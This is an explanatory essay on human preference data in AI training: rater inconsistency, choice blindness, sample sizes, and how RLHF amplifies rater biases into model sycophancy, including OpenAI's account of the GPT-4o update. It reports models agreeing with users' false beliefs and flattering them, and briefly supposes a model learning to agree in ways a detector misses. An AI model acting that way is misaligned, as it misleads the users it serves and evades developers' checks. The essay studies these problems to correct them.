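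Self-agreement of 68 percent is compatible with fairly strong preferences. Someone who picks her favourite 80 percent of the time, each time independently, will agree with herself in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of repeats, ignoring the option of calling the two responses about the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one response in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They worry more about answers that reflect no preference, and they distinguish four kinds of response. Their examples come from PRISM, where some people scored an identical reply more than once.

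| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example, with scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
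| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These labels are their interpretation and depend partly on the topic, because they assumed that nobody has a stable preference about a routine greeting. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

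They propose four consistency tests: repeating an item later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two responses, and comparing a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. A rater who answers an identical item differently the second time may have a non-attitude, while an answer that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference. Sensitivity to order suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts. A rater whose answers to related items conflict may have no position, or one that is still forming.

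Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to test whether wording affected how people rated requests. In that study, 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant nearly the same thing. In 17 percent of cases, a person's two scores for such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

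### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests. In their appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all annotators, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, about 11 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together that makes 28 requests, or 18.7 percent, so the reported figure seems to combine the two comparisons.

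Choosing different raters still changes a large share of the verdicts. That share would probably be smaller for ordinary requests, because Li and colleagues deliberately picked many borderline ones, where one or two votes can decide the majority.

Removing raters can also remove a point of view. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points higher for harm on average. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. By this measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm a high score looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a question about prevention from a request for methods, although the second person may be reading more carefully. Checking whether raters give the same answer when shown an identical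 pair again avoids this problem.

For routine annotation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They also say that judging one person's reliability takes 15 to 20 repeats, which at those rates means at least 190 items per rater. A rater who judges 20 pairs has done too few for this. In a small experiment, the experimenter can invite a random set of raters back a few days later to estimate the whole group's consistency, but should not exclude anyone over one or two changed answers. It is still unclear whether excluding or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

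### A consistent rater with another question in mind

A rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" can pass every consistency test. Shown the same pair of responses a week later, she picks the warm one again. She also picks it when the question asks which response "assists" the applicant, because to her, assisting a frightened person means reassuring them. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't change her choice, and she chooses similarly for other applicants. Her preference is genuine, but it isn't what the experimenter wanted to measure.

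A minority of raters who read "helpful" as "supportive" could account for the whole apparent feel weight. If they make up a quarter of raters and choose the warm response 95 percent of the time, the rest need to choose it only 46 percent of the time to produce the overall 58 percent in pairs known to have equal results.

To check for this, the experimenter can randomly assign raters to choose the more helpful response, the more comforting one, or the one more likely to get a complete request sent. If the answers about helpfulness closely match those about comfort, many raters may be treating the two as the same. Or they may have thought about it and decided that comfort matters most, so the experimenter should interview some of them about what they took the question to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 such interviews. They also recommend differential item functioning, a statistical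 method for finding items that people from different groups answer differently even though they agree on the rest.

A single helpfulness rating can also hide differences between responses. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), members of the public gave broadly similar helpfulness ratings to emotional-support replies written in different personas, even though the replies differed in behavior. By majority vote, they spotted only 60 percent of the endorsements that both expert annotators had marked. Taking the user's side raised ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If a warm response also endorses the user more, the comparison would therefore overstate the effect of warmth, and ordinary raters might not notice the difference. So trained annotators should also check the responses.

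### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Asking raters why they chose the warm response might seem simpler, and some developers of preference data already collect such explanations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and the researchers searched these for keywords. If a justification contained "accurate", for example, they associated it with correctness.

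An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt such explanations. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After 10 of these choices, they saw a new page with a single response, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of the 10 pages, the response was actually the one they had rejected.

Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. One participant had chosen a response that discussed the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

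Wu sorted the explanations with the help of language models and checked the results by hand. In 21 percent of the swaps, the explanation described the response that the participant had rejected. In another 34.5 percent, it matched the original choice, so these participants apparently remembered some of what they had read. In 35.5 percent, it was too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response", and in the remaining 9 percent, the participant reported the swap.

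The swap came after the participant had chosen, so the 91 percent is not an error rate for ratings. It also doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. Nine people who had reported none of their swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. The page showed only one response, which made a swap harder to spot than if it had shown both. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 percent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close and that people had little reason to remember their choice.

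Still, if people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, a plausible reason is weak evidence of what caused a real choice. An experimenter should estimate the weights from how choices change when warmth or outcomes change. Written explanations are more useful for finding confusion, as when a rater writes that the applicant will be comforted by a response she will never see. The experimenter should ask for them after the last pair, because earlier studies cited by Wu found that people's later choices shifted towards options they had been misled into thinking they had picked.

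### Raters under strain

A rater's preferences may also depend on her state of mind. Annotation can involve long exposure to disturbing material, insecure contracts and little support. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that acknowledge distress at once, validate it unconditionally and delay practical advice. If so, the same person might prefer the practical reply at the start of a hard week and the comforting one at the end.

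Adding more raters would not cancel this out if strain pushed them all the same way. In one of the paper's illustrations, strained raters make a fifth of the judgments, and strain raises their chance of choosing a certain response by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, or log-odds of 0.12. If the drift penalty, τ, is 0.2, as in the earlier training example, the trained model's odds of giving that response would rise by a factor of e^(0.12/0.2), or about 1.8.

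So far this is only a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that they have no direct evidence of its effect on preference raters. They make five predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation increases with the total time they have been exposed to the content.
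- Trained models validate users most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral ones.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation, relative to practical redirection, when users are distressed.
- When a prompt is on the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

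Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern models, which may be warm because their developers wanted them to be. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

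The housing experiment allows a modest test of whether the strain of reading distressing messages makes raters favour warmth. If the pairs appear in random order and raters choose the warm response more often towards the end, tiredness could be the reason, but the pairs themselves can't be. To separate strain from tiredness, the experimenter could give some raters equally long messages about neutral matters before a final set of housing pairs. If only the raters who had read distressing messages shifted towards warmth, strain would be a more likely explanation than tiredness.

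### How many judgments

In the invented results, 70 percent of raters chose the warm response when equal results were hidden and 58 percent did when they were shown. To plan for a difference of that size, the experimenter has to choose the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A common choice is 80 percent, with a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The usual approximation, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can apply, gives the number of judgments in each group:

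n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.960 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. With shares of 0.70 and 0.58, n is 7.85 × 0.4536 / 0.0144, or about 247 judgments per group. With 100 per group, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 43 percent. Detecting a difference half as large, 70 percent versus 64 percent, would take about 960 per group. Unstable answers also increase the required sample size. If one rater in five clicks at random, the shares become 66 and 56.4 percent, and the experimenter needs about 400 judgments per group.

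The formula assumes independent judgments, as if 247 people in each group judged one pair each. Twenty judgments from one rater contain less information than twenty from different raters, because a rater who likes warmth will tend to choose it repeatedly. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to groups of similar test prompts. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and each group needs about 717 judgments.

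| Judgments per rater | Design effect | Judgments per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 247 | 247 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 346 | 70 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 717 | 36 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1,459 | 30 |

Collecting more judgments from each rater soon helps very little. Going from 20 to 50 each doubles the total number of judgments but reduces the number of raters needed per group by only six. If judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, fewer than 25 raters per group would not be enough, however many judgments each made.

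The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the real figure could be higher. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of toxic comments, which annotators had judged in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for the same people rating a whole batch, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also give similar ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

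The experimenter also needs many different pairs of responses, because thousands of judgments about one pair mostly show what people think of that pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends a pilot with 30 to 100 judgments. A pilot helps find confusing instructions, but it gives only a rough estimate of the effect. If 58 percent of 50 independent judgments favour the warm response, the true share could plausibly be from 44 to 72 percent. It is safer to base the main study's sample size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice than on the pilot's estimate.

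Evidence that warmth has little effect takes even more data. Suppose the experimenter considers the feel weight negligible if fewer than 55 percent of raters choose the warm response when they know the results are equal. If the true share is 50 percent, about 785 independent judgments give an 80 percent chance that the whole 95 percent confidence interval falls below 55 percent. With 20 judgments per rater and the same correlation, the total rises to about 2,276 judgments from 114 raters. These totals cover only pairs with equal results, so pairs with unequal results need additional judgments.

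### What to fix before collecting data

The experimenter should publish the plan before recruiting the main sample, a step known as preregistration. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on the exclusions or the comparison that give the most interesting result. For the housing experiment, the plan should cover at least these points:

1. All raters take the same quiz before the computer assigns them to a group. It checks that they know the figures describe many applicants, not one person's luck. The plan gives the pass mark and says how the analysis will treat people who fail.
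2. The computer randomises the order of the pairs and which response appears on the left. The plan gives the exact wording of the question and the number of raters who will judge the same pairs again later.
3. The two responses in each pair differ in length by no more than 5 percent. Two welfare advisers confirm that both are accurate, and that any practical extra, such as a draft letter, appears in both or is a difference the experiment is meant to test.
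4. People outside the main sample score every response from 1 to 7 for warmth, competence, clarity and agreement with the applicant. The warm response must score at least two points higher for warmth and within half a point on everything else. Trained annotators also check for endorsement, and the experimenter rewrites any pair that fails.
5. The plan sets the number of raters and of judgments per rater, and the analysis treats all of one rater's judgments as a cluster.
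6. The hypothesis is that raters favour warmth even when they know the results are equal. It fails if the 95 percent interval for the warm response's share lies entirely below 55 percent. If the interval includes both 50 and 55 percent, the experimenter reports the result as inconclusive.

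## Applying the results to feedback data and model training

Developers have large datasets of human choices between AI responses, most of which were not collected in controlled experiments. These choices show which features of a response raters tend to reward, but not why. The reason matters because training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

### What existing choices reveal

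In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. The researchers then used these comparisons in a logistic regression to predict which response the rater had chosen. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3 percent of the pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

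No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a neural network that finds recurring features in the text automatically. In seven datasets, a small number of features that people could describe in words accounted for most of what could be predicted about raters' choices. The method also separates the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. If the two responses in every pair are equally warm, even a strong preference for warmth won't show up in the data.

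Two analyses of the PRISM ratings suggest that warmth matters less than substance or length. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate the probability that a text shows qualities such as compassion. By their coefficients, a ten-percentage-point rise in a combined measure of reasoning and nuance went with a score about 13 percent higher, compared with about 2 percent for the same rise in compassion. The paper gives 24 percent for reasoning because it divides the effect of a full-scale rise by ten, which overstates the effect of a ten-point rise.

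The results also depended on whether the feedback was measured by scores or by top choices. Toxic responses got lower scores on average but were more likely to be the top-rated response, mainly in conversations about controversial topics. A developer who kept only the top choices would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what most people thought of toxic responses.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 29,347 PRISM responses with other responses to the same prompt. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, with the other measured features held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in refusals and disclaimers went with a score 2.1 points lower.

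A weak average correlation can hide a strong one in some kinds of conversation. If raters reward sympathy after a bereavement but dislike it in a tax calculation, the average correlation could be near zero. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that raters' choices had a correlation of only 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers, but warns that features with little effect alone can matter in combination.

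### Liked for itself or taken as a sign

Length shows why these regressions can't identify raters' motives. The participants in PRISM also rated the qualities of the responses they had chosen, and Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. They may have enjoyed the length or taken it as a sign that the response was well informed. Psychologists describe the second process with the lens model of judgment, in which people use visible cues to infer a quality they can't observe directly.

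The same ambiguity affects warmth. In the invented housing experiment, raters who couldn't see the outcomes gave the warm response a lead of 0.85. A regression on their choices would attribute the whole lead to warmth, although only 0.32 of it reflected feel and about 0.52 reflected a mistaken belief that warm responses work better.

Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, in their regression, but a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing response is the truthful one. The coefficient for agreement therefore combines a preference for agreement with honest mistakes about the facts, even though the regression includes a measure of actual quality.

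Asking raters how good they thought each response was doesn't solve the problem either. The PRISM participants gave those opinions after choosing, so they may have judged a response factual because they already liked it. Existing choices are still useful for deciding which features to test and in which kinds of conversation.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a warm response has a reward advantage of 0.3 over a plain one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 57 percent of raters prefer the warm response. If the penalty for departing from the original model has strength τ, training multiplies the odds that the model gives the warm response rather than the plain one by e^(0.3/τ). When τ is 0.1, this factor is e³, or about 20.

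| Penalty strength, τ | Odds multiplied by | Warm share if the model started at 50% | Warm share if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% | 17% |

If the model starts out giving the warm response half the time and the penalty is 1, it ends up giving that response exactly as often as raters prefer it. Any weaker penalty exaggerates their preference. The largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression raise the probability that raters prefer a response from 50 to 56 percent, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.24. At a penalty of 0.1, that advantage would multiply the odds of the model giving the warm response by about 11. These figures describe an ideal optimum. The change in a real model also depends on its capacity and the training procedure, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note.

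Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, sort the responses that the original model might produce into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let M be the average of e^(r/τ) within each group, where r is a response's score. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M_agree / M_correct

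Training increases agreement if M is larger for the agreeing responses. When the penalty is strong, the group with the higher average score has the larger M, but when the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can determine which group's M is larger.

Suppose all the correcting responses score 0.2, while 90 percent of the agreeing ones score 0 and the other 10 percent, which are beautifully written, score 1. The agreeing responses then have a lower average score, 0.1. If the model agreed half the time before training, a penalty of 1 lowers agreement to 49 percent, but a penalty of 0.2 raises it to 85 percent. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

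The paper attributes the difference in scores to the raters. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds in comparisons between the two favour agreement. The kind of response that wins most comparisons can still score lower on average. For example, if raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten but prefer correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average log-odds for agreement are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or −0.11, and the reward model favours correction.

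To find out how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had an ordinary model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more responses, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement scored higher on average, and less often on the rest.

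This is good evidence that a biased reward model causes sycophancy when it is used to select responses. It doesn't show why the original raters favoured agreement. The effect also isn't uniform, since some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2. When they prompted that reward model to value truth, using it to choose the best of many responses gave more truthful answers.

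Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because she is likely to believe any misconception it contains. They haven't tested this. If it is true, feedback from users rating their own conversations needs more correction than feedback from annotators.

### Models trained to be warm

Training a model to be warmer can reduce its accuracy even when nobody rewards a wrong answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 real exchanges to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

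The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without personal context. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief.

To check what caused the errors, the researchers trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models' scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that one small model did worse on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently.

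In the experiment, training these models towards a warm style made them less accurate. This doesn't show that human feedback has the same effect, because the models learned by imitation rather than from raters' choices. But even raters who use warmth only to break ties might do harm, since a model that learns warmth from thousands of their choices might become less accurate on other questions. Nobody appears to have tested this.

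### What OpenAI concluded about GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did involve human feedback, but it offers weaker evidence about cause. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its methods to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it described a more complicated failure in a fuller account.

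According to OpenAI, several changes to the model, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, and the clicks score it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the clicks have the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

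Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations and the small user trial looked good, so OpenAI released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Even comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the clicks wouldn't show whether users clicked because they enjoyed the flattery or because they believed it.

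### Correcting a dataset

A developer with 100,000 existing comparisons could run the experiment on a random subset and use the results to correct the rest.

1. Sort the comparisons by type of task, such as benefits advice, medical questions and bereavement, and draw a random sample from each.
2. Run the test with hidden and shown outcomes on warm and plain versions of the sampled responses, using raters from the original pool and the question they were originally asked.
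3. For each type of task, estimate the outcome weight, the feel weight and how much better raters wrongly expect warm responses to work.
4. Correct the scores for the remaining comparisons, or collect new choices from raters who know the outcomes.

Estimating weights by task is more realistic than estimating them by rater. In PRISM, where people had a median of six conversations, Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations and found almost no correlation between the two sets (about 0.02). Differences between kinds of conversation were easier to detect. For instance, length raised ratings more in conversations about controversial topics. The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) could help choose the task types. It groups responses by topic, looks for traits that raters reward in each group, and keeps only effects with the same sign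 in both halves of the data.

The developer can't sensibly adjust a single vote, because there is no way to know whether warmth decided it. But the developer can include the bias in the formula used to train the reward model:

log-odds of choosing A = (s_A − s_B) + (b + m)(F_A − F_B)

Here s is the corrected score that the reward model learns, F is a response's warmth, b is the feel weight, and m is the extra advantage that warmth gets from raters' mistaken expectations. The experiment supplies b and m, so the reward model only has to account for the part of each choice that b and m don't explain. The developer then trains the AI on s alone.

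Collecting choices from raters who know the outcomes removes m but leaves b. Subtracting only the feel weight leaves m. The table shows the effect of each correction on the invented housing results, assuming a penalty of 0.2.

| Correction | Warm response's remaining lead | Odds of warm to plain after training from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 70 to 1 |
| Subtract the feel weight | 0.52 | 14 to 1 |
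| Show raters the outcomes | 0.32 | 5 to 1 |
| Do both | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Training also amplifies errors in the correction. A sample of 717 judgments from 36 raters is enough to detect the effect of showing outcomes, but it gives a wide 95 percent interval for b, from about 0.07 to 0.58. The bias after training could therefore be a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 18. Estimating that factor to within 1.5 times in either direction would take about 7,000 judgments for each type of task.

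The procedure assumes that weights from the subset also apply to the rest of the data. Random sampling makes the tested comparisons typical of the dataset, but raters may pay more attention than usual when they see outcomes. Raters who made the older choices may have had different instructions, and a newer model may write responses warmer than any in the dataset. The developer can check the assumption by collecting outcome-informed choices on a second random sample and testing whether the corrected scores predict them.

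The weights may also fail to describe how raters judge. A rater may value warmth only up to a point, or only when the advice is sound. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming linear preferences can distort both the estimated importance of each criterion and the resulting rankings. If the experiment shows such a pattern, collecting new labels is safer than relying on a formula.

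Both kinds of correction have precedents. Movva and colleagues found that people voting on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance. They overruled voters' choices for the sake of safety, but did not estimate why people had made those choices.

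Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the score instead, by subtracting a penalty from any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is τ × ln(M_agree / M_correct). In the example with the beautifully written response and τ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.35, even though agreeing responses have the lower average score. They proved that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in training. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

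### People who want comfort

Warmth is often not a fault, unlike agreeing with a false belief, which nearly always is. Unless the experimenter has measured relief separately, part of the feel weight may reflect comfort that the recipient would have felt. Subtracting all of that weight could produce a model that gives a grieving person a list of funeral directors without offering any comfort.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a benchmark showing that models fail in both directions. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 invented requests for advice and scored 4,134 responses from 18 models. They used a deletion test, in which a scorer mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and judges whether the rest is still a useful answer. For example, suppose a user has lost his job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that only tells him to take his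 time and lean on friends would have almost nothing left after the deletion.

Some requests involved a practical obstacle, such as a missed deadline. For these, models offered comfort or encouragement instead of a practical answer in 0 to 37.7 percent of responses, depending on the model. Other requests, like "I just need to vent", asked only for support, and models responded with unwanted problem-solving up to 41.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 never made the first mistake but made the second 22.9 percent of the time. The benchmark reports the two rates separately because an average would hide this difference.

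Ariel and Laban also found that preference training can reduce empty comfort. They compared successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on requests that combined distress with a practical obstacle. Comfort displaced the answer in 52.3 percent of responses both before and after the model was trained to imitate good examples. After preference training, that share fell to 13.8 percent. Language models scored the responses, and the result may depend on the preferences used. Still, it is evidence that preference training does not always favour the feel of help over its substance.

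Developers could avoid removing comfort from responses by training one model to predict the recipient's relief and another to predict the practical outcome. They would train both on what recipients reported or did, not on raters' impressions. They would then combine the two scores using stated weights, for instance by counting a point of relief as half a unit and ten percentage points of success as one unit.

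When the woman first writes that her housing benefit has stopped, the practical reply gives her a 30-point better chance of getting it back, worth 3 units, and the comforting reply gives her two more points of relief, worth 1 unit, so the practical reply leads by 2 units. A week later she writes that she has sent the form and can't sleep. Nothing she does that night will affect the decision, so her chance of getting the benefit back is the same with either reply, and the comforting reply leads by 1 unit. With the same weights, the better reply changes with her situation, whereas a fixed bonus or penalty for warmth would be the same for both messages.
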